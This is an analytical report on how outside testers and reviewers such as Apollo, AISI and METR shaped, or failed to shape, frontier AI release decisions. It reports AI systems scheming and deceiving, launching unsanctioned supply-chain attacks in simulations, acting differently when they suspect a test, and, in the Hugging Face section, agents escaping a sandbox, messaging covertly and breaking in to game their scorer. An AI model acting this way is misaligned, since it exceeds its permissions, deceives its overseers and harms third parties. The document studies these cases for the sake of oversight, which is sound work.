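Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, published in May 2025, includes an outside tester's advice against release, which is rarer than a list of flaws. Apollo tested an early version of the model and advised Anthropic not to deploy it, either publicly or inside the company, because it schemed and deceived so often.

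Anthropic said its own staff had seen similar behaviour in early versions and had changed the training in response. It believed these changes had largely solved the problem, and it released a later version. Apollo's advice concerned a version that never reached the public, so Anthropic did not simply overrule Apollo.

The disclosure gives critics a good starting point, but they need more evidence. Apollo judged the early version, while the reassurance about the released version came from Anthropic. The most convincing evidence would be results from Apollo running the same tests on both versions, with its opinion on whether its objection still stood. Anthropic attributed the changes in training to problems its own staff had noticed, so it is also unclear how much Apollo's advice mattered. Apollo may have prompted a change, strengthened the case for one already under way, or confirmed what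 the company knew.

Outsiders learned of the advice when the model launched. By then they could criticise the decision, but it was too late to argue for delaying the launch until Apollo had repeated its tests.

### AISI's two reports on Astra

OpenAI's main argument for releasing GPT-6 Astra despite its less readable reasoning was that the model respected restrictions better than GPT-5.6 Sol. A test AISI ran before the release suggests the opposite.

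AISI placed Astra in simulations of difficult cybersecurity exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra tried to compromise software projects outside the exercise, which were also simulated, in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. OpenAI included these figures in its system card on launch day, together with AISI's warning that Astra often suspected a simulation and might behave differently in the real world.

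OpenAI's summary of AISI's work gave these rates only for Astra. On September 28, more than three weeks after the launch, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) added that Astra carried out such attacks at a higher rate than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5.

OpenAI based its release decision on a comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol, and AISI's independent comparison came out the opposite way. AISI's result does not prove that OpenAI was wrong, since the institute tested one narrow kind of behaviour with protective filters off, while OpenAI's tests covered a wider range of situations. AISI may also have finished its comparison only after the launch. When OpenAI explains its confidence in the release, it refers to "our alignment evaluations" and does not discuss how AISI's findings affected that confidence. None of the six entries in the card's change log, the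 last from September 29, mentions AISI's comparison.

AISI's December report, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), raises fewer problems for OpenAI. It describes tests on a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI built the network with the security firm SpecterOps and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 runs it completed, and a fault in AISI's infrastructure cut short a twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

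AISI concluded that this supported OpenAI's Critical rating for both models. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), AISI judged that the models had met the part of the threshold on new attacks by carrying one out from start to finish.

But AISI also disclosed a mistake in setting up the network. The models had no login details, but they began with more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, as though an attacker had already gained a foothold. A critic can therefore argue that the models did not carry out the whole attack, because they never had to break in from outside. AISI plans to test starting from outside and starting with a foothold separately in its next version, which should show how much the mistake mattered. It also acknowledged that the network was smaller than most corporate networks and had no security team watching it, and that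 GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time or different prompting.

These admissions make the report easier to contest and more believable. If AISI had published only the success rate, no outsider could have raised the strongest objection to its conclusion.

AISI's report probably had little effect on OpenAI's decision to rate GPT-6.2 Astra Critical. AISI tested the model from November 10 to 13, and OpenAI published the rating in its system card on November 17. AISI's report came out two weeks later and gave the public an independent reason to believe the rating. According to Thesis9, OpenAI told the Guardian that it had launched the model with tighter safeguards for risky cybersecurity requests and extra checks on people who wanted broader access. These measures are a sensible response to a dangerous ability, but the timing alone is not enough to establish whether AISI's findings prompted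 any of them.

### Cases that companies do not publish

Companies choose most of the cases that outsiders hear about, and there was a reason for each of these to become public. Millions of people were using GPT-4o when it began to flatter them, so OpenAI could hardly withdraw the update without an explanation. Anthropic could present Apollo's advice as a problem it had already dealt with. AISI's December result agreed with the company's own rating.

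A finding that changed nothing is much less likely to become public. If a tester warns that a model is unsafe, the company releases it anyway and no visible harm follows, neither side has an obvious reason to revisit whether the company was right or just lucky. The Astra card is a partial exception, since OpenAI included AISI's unfavourable results in it but released the model anyway.

Outsiders can also miss warnings that worked, because a company that cancels a release over a red team's report may never announce that the model existed. They therefore can't tell from the published cases how often testers change decisions, and those cases could make companies look more or less responsive than they are.

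A developer could correct much of this without publishing dangerous details. With each release, it could report the number of serious findings, how many it fixed and retested, how many it accepted as tolerable, and how many testers advised against launch. An independent reviewer could check these totals against the confidential reports.

### Red-team records and the five questions

A red-teaming rule set in advance would specify which kinds of findings delay a launch. The Critical threshold partly does this by committing OpenAI to stronger safeguards. The GPT-4o case shows that a rule achieves little without a test attached to it, and that it is hard to write a rule for a tester's vague but correct suspicion.

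AISI's December report presents its evidence most openly, disclosing the number of runs, the failures and the setup error. For GPT-4o, outsiders have only OpenAI's description of what the testers noticed.

OpenAI gave its fullest reasons when it explained a mistake. Its account of the GPT-4o launch sets out the evidence on each side and why OpenAI gave more weight to one side. The Astra card does not do this for the conflict between AISI's tests and its own. Anthropic said it released Claude Opus 4 after Apollo's warning because it had largely fixed the problem, which an outside tester could check.

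None of these records names the person who weighed the finding and decided to proceed. OpenAI's account of GPT-4o attributes the choice to "we". Testers can also be anonymous. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), AISI's technical report, credits a team without listing individuals, though this matters less because AISI did not decide on the release.

Testers with access can change a product, as CAISI did within a day, and a company can reverse an update in less than a week if it behaves badly enough in public. But the disputed findings on GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Astra became public only at launch or afterwards, so nobody except the few testers and company staff involved could use them to argue for a delay.

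## What reviewers with inside access found

Few red-teamers get to examine the argument that a company builds on their results from testing a model. An external reviewer reads that argument, including parts the public can't see, and judges whether the evidence supports it. METR, the nonprofit that introduced the idea of safety frameworks, has reviewed Anthropic's risk arguments this way since 2025 and has found mistakes that readers of the published reports could not have found.

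### How an external review works

Anthropic gives METR the full text of a risk report and, usually, some of the evidence behind it. METR's staff question Anthropic's staff in a shared chat channel, then pick out the report's main claims and grade each one in three ways. They grade adequacy of information by whether Anthropic explained its evidence clearly or left gaps it could easily have filled, and analytical rigour by whether the reasoning supports the claim. They also state whether they agree with the claim, based on evidence from the report or elsewhere. A claim can therefore get a poor grade for rigour even if METR thinks it is true.

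METR sorts its objections by severity. A minor issue is very unlikely to affect the report's main conclusion, a significant one creates real uncertainty about a claim, and a critical one would probably lead METR to reject the conclusion. METR found no critical issues in its first three reviews.

It also examines what kind of material Anthropic cuts from the public version, whether the stated reasons are accurate, whether the cuts fairly balance the company's interests and the public's, and whether any hidden passage bears on METR's own disagreements.

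Anthropic sees drafts of METR's review and can revise its report in response, so the final review may list fewer faults than METR originally found. An early draft of the first review listed 17 minor issues and six significant ones, while the published version listed nine minor issues and three significant ones.

### Two reviews of sabotage risk

In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed with Anthropic that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe through harmful actions of their own, such as spoiling safety research or planting bad data in a later model's training.

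The most valuable result came from a question about chains of thought. METR asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including that it had not directly trained the model's written reasoning to win people's approval. Anthropic first replied that the training pressure on the reasoning had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. Korbak and colleagues had warned about such pressure three months earlier, and Anthropic apparently hadn't known how much there was.

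METR still had to take a good deal on trust. It wanted to check the company's answers against the accounts of employees who had not seen them, but had completed only one interview by the time it published. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies. It also could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much the computing power behind its models had grown.

Anthropic (2025) said it had cut material that would make misuse easier or reveal commercial secrets without enough benefit to the public. METR found the cuts reasonable, but some of the cut material had influenced its view of what the models could do, so it recommended that Anthropic at least summarise that material. Anthropic added a description of what it had shared with METR, so readers could see what kind of evidence they were missing.

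In March 2026, METR completed a second review, this time of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) again agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low but not negligible. METR was less satisfied with the argument. Anthropic had claimed that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide dangerous goals from Anthropic's tests, and METR marked its agreement with this claim as "uncertain", mainly because the model might recognise that the tests were artificial. METR also recommended that Anthropic monitor nearly all use of Claude Code, its programming tool, up from 10%.

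Private information did not always help Anthropic's case. The company told METR that its experiments with one covert sabotage test had methodological problems, and that Opus 4.6 had probably done worse on the test than the published score suggested. The disclosure made the model seem slightly less dangerous, but also made METR slightly more inclined to expect undetected problems in Anthropic's other experiments.

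Anthropic had made five redactions, four to protect intellectual property and one for public safety. METR thought that publishing any of the five passages would have done the company some harm and given the public little information about the risk. Its complaints were minor. One of the four intellectual property redactions covered material that was commercially sensitive but not intellectual property, and Anthropic could have published part of another passage with little harm. So there is no sign that Anthropic used redactions in this report to hide a serious weakness. But METR did not assess whether the report should have included other information that Anthropic had shared only in private correspondence, and the next review depended on information of that kind.

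### The survey of 16 employees

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic discussed the danger that AI could automate research. It argued that Opus 4.6 and the company's less capable models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe this way, because Opus 4.6 was not close to being able to do all the work that research requires. Anthropic's models had reached the top of most of its tests of autonomous work, so it could no longer use those tests to measure how far a model was from the danger level. It relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own employees instead.

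METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) identifies several problems with the survey. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools and supporting software. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".

If all 16 employees had thought the chance was 40%, each would have chosen the lowest answer. Anthropic would have got the same result if they had all thought the chance was one in a thousand, but it could reasonably call the risk very low only in the second case. METR suggested adding an option for a chance below 1%, or letting people write in any percentage.

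The survey's wording may also have encouraged reassuring answers. Employees read at the start that the survey was one of the main inputs for deciding whether the model had reached a higher danger level. The heading above the key question referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR considered this a minor problem. It had more serious doubts about whether employees could judge such things accurately, because its own randomised trials of AI's effects on programmers had made it sceptical of people's estimates.

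#### One missing answer

Eleven of the 16 employees chose the lowest answer at first. Three others thought Opus 4.6 would probably be able to replace an entry-level researcher within three months, and two thought it already could. Anthropic contacted these five again and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model's abilities on reflection.

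METR saw only summaries of these conversations. It found no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed the five employees hard, but noted that people may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than in a survey. Anthropic followed up only with the employees whose answers implied more risk, so it would not have caught mistakes by any of the other eleven who might have misread the question in the opposite direction.

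One of the five never directly gave a new answer. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", and wrote in the Risk Report that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR objected that the report's claim was inaccurate. Fifteen people had put the chance below 50%, some of them only after Anthropic contacted them again, and one had not directly answered the question.

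A careful member of the public could have found some of the survey's weaknesses. Anthropic had disclosed in the model's system card that five people first answered differently, so anyone who compared the two documents could see that the apparent agreement came only after the follow-up. But Anthropic's explanation covered all five people and did not indicate that one of them had not given a new answer. The two documents did not contradict each other on this point, and Anthropic did not mark anything as redacted. The only evidence of the mistake was in Anthropic's private correspondence with METR.

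METR had missed the mistake in March. Anthropic had cited the same survey in the sabotage report, and when METR reviewed that report, it criticised the company for overstating the result but still said that all five people had changed their answers to negative ones. So a reviewer with inside access can repeat a company's error until someone asks about the relevant detail.

The miscount affected only one answer in 16, and the coarse scale probably weakened Anthropic's argument more. Still, the miscount made a divided and partly incomplete result look unanimous. Anthropic also left out the word "modest" when it described the improvements employees were asked to imagine, which made the result sound a little stronger than it was. Readers would have needed the questionnaire to notice the omission.

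#### The right conclusion on other evidence

METR also objected that Anthropic had ruled out only full automation. Progress could speed up enormously without full automation if AI carried out every experiment while people still chose the direction of research. Anthropic also treated AI research as an early indicator for other dangerous fields without giving an argument for it.

In its summary of the original review, METR (2026) concluded that the evidence was inadequate and that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic based on that evidence alone. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because it had run its own tests of Opus 4.6 and because the public had used the model for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research. METR (2026) also relied on public use in its March review, writing that it would have been less confident if the model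 had not already been available for weeks without a major incident.

The review is good evidence that Opus 4.6 was safe by late April. But it also suggests that Anthropic had not properly shown the model was safe when it decided to release it in February, before there could be any evidence from public use.

METR gave Anthropic two versions of the review on April 27. One assessed the Risk Report as it stood, and the other assumed that Anthropic would correct the count and restore the word "modest". METR published both and advised readers to use the original. This was a good decision, because the corrected version lists fewer faults and discusses the missing answer only in an appendix.

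### The review of four companies

For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, METR itself assessed the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally, instead of grading an argument written by a company. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, and shared private information about how it used and monitored them.

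METR investigated whether such agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running by themselves without people's knowledge or permission. It looked at whether the agents were able to do this, whether they might try, and whether the companies' safeguards would stop them. It concluded that agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but could not make them hard to shut down. It expected the danger to become much greater in the following months.

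METR wrote a private report for each company, and each company decided what private information of its own METR could publish. None of the companies had the right to approve the public report. METR sent them a draft a week before publication as a courtesy and made only minor edits to improve accuracy or add information.

A company could also avoid bad publicity by leaving the project. Until it approved the use of its private information, it could leave without anyone announcing that it had taken part. If five companies had joined and one had dropped out after reading a damning private report, the public would have seen a report on four companies and had no reason to suspect a fifth. There is no evidence that this happened, but the companies with the most to hide would have had the strongest reason to leave.

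METR disclosed the compromises it made. It depends on good relationships with companies, and it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither easy to defend nor very relevant to its main findings. It mentioned redactions only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. That may have been a reasonable compromise to persuade four competitors to take part in a pilot, but customers and legislators would often want those comparisons.

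### Who reviewed the August 2026 Risk Report

Anthropic published its August 2026 Risk Report without an outside review. Constantin noted that the Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested one but had not. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, praised the company for volunteering many embarrassing facts over 186 pages, but thought the Trust should at least ask for a review next time.

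METR later reviewed two sections. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* on October 20. They described their work as relatively lightweight because they based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. METR had seen much more of the underlying evidence in its earlier reviews.

METR had far more evidence for its November review of the section on automated research. The review was part of a larger investigation into how much AI was speeding up research at the company. METR's staff interviewed employees and saw data on training and computing power, test scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future model. METR had doubts about whether the models had stayed below the threshold, but it agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low.

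According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the investigation's main findings were that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to three times, and that AI itself was probably responsible for most of the increase. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but describes the investigation as her colleagues' work, concluded from these findings that Anthropic had crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. METR had objected in the spring that progress might speed up well before full automation, and within about six months this had become the central question.

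The public can't check most of this because of Anthropic's heavy redactions. According to METR, the company said they were meant to avoid helping other developers move faster. That is a serious reason, since a detailed account of how to speed up AI research could worsen the danger METR was investigating. METR was able to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but it warned that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. If so, a second group of experts might have reached a different conclusion from the same material, which is a good reason to have more than one reviewer.

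Neither of METR's reviews covered the report's section on chemical and biological weapons. This gap matters because Anthropic had recently changed one of the thresholds the section applies. According to Constantin, the threshold for novel weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people who wanted to make them, and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic reported that its models may give such people significant help but do not meet the new threshold. An outsider would want to know whether the models had met the old one. Mowshowitz expects companies to adjust a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and thinks they should need much stronger grounds to do so.

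METR acknowledged in the spring that it lacks expertise in biological and chemical weapons, so it would not be the right reviewer for that question. Anthropic has since begun working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks.

### Independence from the company under review

In October 2026, Anthropic gave METR much better access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would have nearly the same access as an employee and would publish its own results. 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that six METR staff had received company computers and a place to work, and that Anthropic could not veto the publication of their risk analysis. Anthropic linked the arrangement to the pledge on outside evaluators it had made in September when it signed the White House Accord.

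Companies have had quite different amounts of control over what METR published.

| METR's work | What the company could do to the text | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot sabotage review, October 2025 | Review it before publication, on the informal understanding that this was only to protect secrets | Anthropic made no changes |
| Opus 4.6 sabotage review, March 2026 | Redact it or veto publication | METR reworded one minor issue to reveal less |
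| Review of the February Risk Report, April 2026 | Redact it or veto publication | Anthropic made no redactions |
| Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | Withhold its private information or leave unannounced, but not veto the report | Companies removed some supporting details |
| Misalignment review, October 2026 | Redact it or veto publication | Anthropic made no redactions; METR made minor changes after its comments |
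| Assessment of research acceleration, November 2026 | Redact private information | Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative |

Anthropic never vetoed any of the reviews that METR published, but outsiders would probably not have heard about a review it had blocked. Even an unused veto can influence a reviewer, because the reviewer knows that a very harsh text might never appear. Redaction is a smaller threat to honesty as long as the reviewer can disclose it, as METR could.

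The writer SE Gyges doubts that better terms are enough. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), Gyges argued that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic socially, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot take away. METR had itself disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges compared this with financial auditing, where having lived with or dated the people under audit would normally be a conflict of interest.

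Gyges is right about authority, since Anthropic invited METR in and could end the arrangement. The evidence on bias is more mixed. METR publicly called Anthropic's evidence inadequate in the spring, and in November, about seven weeks after Gyges wrote, it challenged the company's position on its own threshold. But METR also admitted that it sometimes held back unflattering claims, which is the kind of effect one would expect when a reviewer needs to be invited back. Rules on conflicts of interest exist partly because outsiders can't measure such effects case by case.

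METR has also assessed an Anthropic model before launch, on weaker terms. METR (2026) made a preliminary assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1's research abilities under an unpaid agreement. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR also had ten business days to run a few tests of its own. Anthropic could edit METR's summary, and METR then approved the final text for the system card. To influence a release, an outsider needs a review at this stage, but with the access and editorial freedom that METR had in its later work.

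### Levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) offers a way to compare such reviews. It argues that publication alone cannot justify trust in the most advanced developers, because many relevant details must stay confidential and take expertise to interpret. It proposes that independent auditors examine private evidence and publish conclusions that others can rely on, as financial auditors do. The lead author, Miles Brundage, works at AVERI, an organisation that promotes such audits. Three of the many co-authors work at METR, so the proposal partly reflects the views of people who carry out these reviews.

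The paper defines four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit can justify. At the lowest level, AAL-1, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them and mostly assess a particular system. Brundage and colleagues place the best practice of early 2026 at this level and recommend it as a minimum for advanced AI in general. They recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. At that level, auditors see more private information, rely less on the company's statements and examine the company as a whole. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at AAL-3 or AAL-4.

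The survey shows why a company's statements are a weak basis for an audit. METR learned about the missing answer from Anthropic and had only Anthropic's summaries of the follow-up conversations. In a stricter audit, the reviewers might read the original messages or speak to the five employees themselves. METR's access since October is a step towards AAL-2 because its staff can now look for evidence inside the company instead of waiting to receive it.

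Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to examine how companies make safety decisions, using governance records and interviews with staff. METR's reviews have mostly checked whether Anthropic's claims about its models are true. An auditor who read the minutes of a release meeting could also report whether anyone objected and whether the executives had seen the objection. This would supply much of what system cards leave out.

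To protect auditors' independence, the paper recommends compulsory disclosure of financial relationships, standard contract terms so that companies cannot shop around for a lenient auditor, and a waiting period for anyone moving between audit and company jobs. It also proposes a nonprofit, modelled on the US body that oversees company auditors, that would check the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. These measures address several of Gyges's complaints, but they would not by themselves give an auditor the power to stop a release.

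Audits also go out of date quickly. By the time METR finished its review of the February report, for example, it applied to Opus 4.6 and weaker models but not to the more capable Claude Mythos Preview, which would probably have worried an outsider most. Brundage and colleagues recommend that each audit state the assumptions it depends on and lapse automatically when these no longer hold.

### The reviews and the five questions

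METR used the same three grades and nearly the same severity scale in its first three reviews, so Anthropic and the public could know in advance how it would judge a report. They could be less sure whether a review would take place, because Anthropic's policy requires one only in narrow circumstances. METR also chose which sections to review, and it left out the one on weapons.

External review revealed more of the evidence behind a safety claim than Anthropic's own reports did. The public knows about the missing survey answer and the training pressure on Claude's reasoning because METR asked questions and published what it learned. When Anthropic redacts the evidence, as it did in November, readers have to trust METR instead of Anthropic, which is an improvement as long as METR is independent.

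METR also explains its disagreements in more detail than developers usually explain their decisions. In the 2026 reviews, it quotes the sentence it objects to, grades the problem and gives its reasons, so a critic can dispute a specific grade.

The reviews are less informative about who was responsible. The October review names its three contributors, but METR signed the spring reviews only as an organisation. None identifies who at Anthropic decided to count the missing answer as a negative one, or who accepted the survey as sufficient evidence.

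Challenges from METR have changed what Anthropic wrote, but there is no public case of one delaying a release. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar, some members of Congress asked whether Anthropic would hold back training runs or deployments until METR had finished reviewing a set of incidents at the company, and whether it would publish METR's findings in full. If a company agreed to wait, its reviewers would have some power over the timing of a decision, but the public would still depend on them to raise the right objection.

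## Release decisions that outsiders disputed

METR had private evidence when it challenged Anthropic's arguments. Most critics have only what companies publish, but they have still used it to accuse four developers of breaking their own rules.

Several of the accusations come from the Midas Project, a watchdog group founded by Tyler Johnston. Its public dashboard, Watchtower, tracks changes to companies' safety policies and what the group considers breaches of them. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher presents the group's findings and concludes that companies tend not to keep commitments that would delay a model. The group looks for violations and argues for stricter rules, so its claims need to be checked against the companies' documents.

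### The missing safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex

A table in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lists what the company must do when a model's cybersecurity abilities reach the High threshold. One entry requires safeguards "against misalignment" that meet OpenAI's High standard for "large-scale internal deployment". These safeguards are meant to prevent a model from doing harm that no one asked for, such as sabotaging research. OpenAI might show that the model reliably follows instructions, or that monitors can stop it before it does damage.

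GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model released in February 2026, was the first that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI wrote in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) that it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold, but could not rule it out because the model had passed all three of its cyber tests. The company therefore added protections against misuse by criminals, but it had less protection against misalignment. Monitors had been reviewing staff's use of its coding agents for five months, but only after the event, and OpenAI conceded that this monitoring would not be adequate for a formal report on the risks of internal deployment.

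The Midas Project argued that the High rating required the misalignment safeguards and that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without them, according to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. OpenAI replied that its wording was "ambiguous" and that it had meant to require the safeguards only when High cyber ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. It believed that the model lacked this ability. OpenAI had already conceded that its monitoring fell short, so its defence depended on showing that the safeguards were not required.

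The framework gives OpenAI's reading some support. The words "in conjunction with" do appear in the table, in a neighbouring column that describes the risks of a High model. The only danger from a misaligned model which that column describes is that one with long-range autonomy might get past OpenAI's sandboxes and monitors. The table's entries for biological weapons do not mention this danger, and they do not require misalignment safeguards. It would make sense to require a safeguard only when the danger it addresses is present.

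The literal reading is still stronger. The clause already contains one condition, "large-scale internal deployment", so its drafters could have added another. A second table in the framework calls for a report on misalignment safeguards if a model has both long-range autonomy and a High rating. On OpenAI's reading, the disputed clause would add little to that requirement. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, thought the documents were unambiguous. Gallagher reports that Zvi Mowshowitz and the AI safety writer Steven Adler agreed.

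Even on OpenAI's reading, someone had to establish that the model lacked long-range autonomy. OpenAI admitted that it had no robust test for this and relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench, a set of tasks for AI agents. Its system card contains evidence on both sides. GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of the challenges in a test by Irregular that required it to plan and carry out multi-stage attacks. But OpenAI also wrote that the model's results on simulated networks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and the US government's testers saw it still making progress on difficult tasks after tens of hours. Apollo found that the model was better at sabotage than its predecessors and cautioned that this might weaken safety arguments based on what a model cannot do.

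OpenAI assumed that the model had High cyber ability because it could not rule it out, but assumed that the model lacked High autonomy even though it could not properly measure autonomy. Assuming High autonomy would have required a safeguard that the company did not have ready. OpenAI may have been right about the model, but its published reasons do not explain why it was cautious about one ability and not the other.

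A company spokesperson told Nolan that OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group was among the experts who confirmed the judgement about autonomy. The group is part of OpenAI, so it could hardly settle a dispute between the company and an outsider. California's Attorney General could settle one, because state law now requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, but the office would not say whether it was investigating. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied, and promised to make its meaning more explicit in future versions of the framework. The two sides still disagreed in July, and the clause had not changed when Axios reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework.

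### When Anthropic had to report on Claude Mythos Preview

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required the company to publish a discussion of a new model's risks when it publicly deployed a model that was significantly more capable. The company also had to publish one within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use posed "significant risks above and beyond" those of its public models.

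Anthropic began using Claude Mythos Preview internally on February 24, 2026, and later gave access to a small group of outside customers. On April 7, six weeks after internal use began, it announced the model and Project Glasswing, under which selected organisations would use the model for cybersecurity. It published its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) the same day. Some of the project's first partners appear to have had the model for weeks by then.

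Critics made two complaints about the timing. The stronger one is that if giving the model to selected organisations in April counted as public deployment, so did giving it to selected outside partners in March, and Anthropic should have published its discussion then. Anthropic cited the public deployment rule to explain why it was publishing in April, which suggests that it thought the rule applied. Anthropic could reply that "public" means open to anyone, which Mythos Preview was not, but then neither deadline clearly covers a model that a company gives only to chosen customers.

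The complaint about internal use is weaker because the 30 days start when Anthropic makes its determination, and Anthropic has not said when that was. If it recognised the added risk on the first day, it missed a deadline in late March, but it was on time if it did so on March 8 or later. It may also never have made such a determination. Its risk update put the overall risk at "very low, but higher than for previous models", and the policy did not specify whether the risk had to be significant in itself or only significantly higher than before.

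The delay of a few weeks mattered because Anthropic's staff were already using Mythos Preview heavily, often as an autonomous agent. The risk update is about the danger that a model misuses its access inside the organisation that runs it. While developing the model, the company found errors in its own training, monitoring, testing and security. It did not think these errors made a model of this ability dangerous, but it acknowledged that the same standard of work would be insufficient for more capable models. The update leaves out dangers from use outside the company on the grounds that the model was not generally available, although some customers already had it.

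Anthropic seems not to have answered the complaints publicly. The risk update's change log lists several clarifications made on April 10, but none concern timing. Version 3.1 of the policy, published on April 2, changed the rule on internal models to compare them with models in an earlier Risk Report instead of with public models. This change came too late to affect a deadline in March. Under the version in force in December, the 30 days still run from Anthropic's own determination.

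The right records would easily settle this dispute. An outside reviewer checks Anthropic's compliance with its procedures about once a year, and could ask when the company made its determination and what it understood "public deployment" to mean. But Anthropic has not committed to publishing the reviewer's findings, so the critics might never learn the answers.

### The models that broke into Hugging Face

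The highest-stakes dispute concerns the rule that OpenAI must halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. In cybersecurity, a model can reach the Critical threshold by exploiting unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended systems, or by attacking well-defended targets in new ways.

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that some of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, whose site hosts models and data for much of the AI industry. Hugging Face had reported the intrusion five days earlier without knowing who was behind it. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale, and a more capable model. OpenAI first called the more capable model "pre-release" and a week later described it as an internal research prototype never intended for the public. OpenAI had switched off some of the models' safeguards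 to measure their full abilities.

#### Warnings before the break-in

In its August technical report on the incident, OpenAI acknowledges that it missed warning signs. The models were working as agents, each on its own task and supposedly cut off from the others. In May, some of them found they could leave notes for one another in a shared service that supplied software packages. By May 26, agents had used the same service to reach the internet, and around that time an internal team noticed both activities. An alarm on June 27 led staff to one of the cyber tests, but those on call advised that there was no need to stop it. The service failed on July 4 under the agents' heavy use. OpenAI repaired it, blocked the flaws it had found and resumed the tests on July 7, but the agents reached the internet again the next day.

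Between July 11 and 13, the agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's live systems, where they took credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI did not detect the activity that led it to the cause until July 19. When the service failed, the leaders responsible for handling incidents had not understood the importance of the agents' messages. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

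METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), carried out with Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, and they cooperated to find a way to fool the program that scored them. OpenAI had explained the attack as an attempt to steal the answers, but METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked. If METR is right, protecting the answers would not remove a model's reason to attack the scoring system.

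OpenAI set the scope of the investigation, which excluded its handling of the incident and its planned repairs. The three investigators spent six days at its offices. OpenAI could remove unpublished information, but METR said the report noted anything missing that was important to its conclusions. METR took no fee but accepted roughly $400,000 of free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. It also disclosed that its judgement calls in drafting were affected by a concern that companies might stop inviting investigators in.

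The investigators influenced how much they could see. OpenAI had planned a single visit, but invited them back after they raised questions about the data in their first report, and again after they noted in their second that the data was incomplete. By the end they had about 1,300 full transcripts. The added access made their account of the agents much more reliable, but their remit still did not include judging whether the models had crossed OpenAI's threshold.

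#### Whether the research model was Critical

Several experts thought the incident showed that OpenAI had already crossed the Critical threshold (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…*). Calvin said it looked "awfully like" the internal model had met the Critical definition, and asked whether OpenAI disputed this. Johnston thought a plain reading of the definition supported the same conclusion. But he also thought OpenAI might be able to argue otherwise, because the framework refers to flaws "of all severity levels" and it was unclear whether the ones the agents exploited were severe enough.

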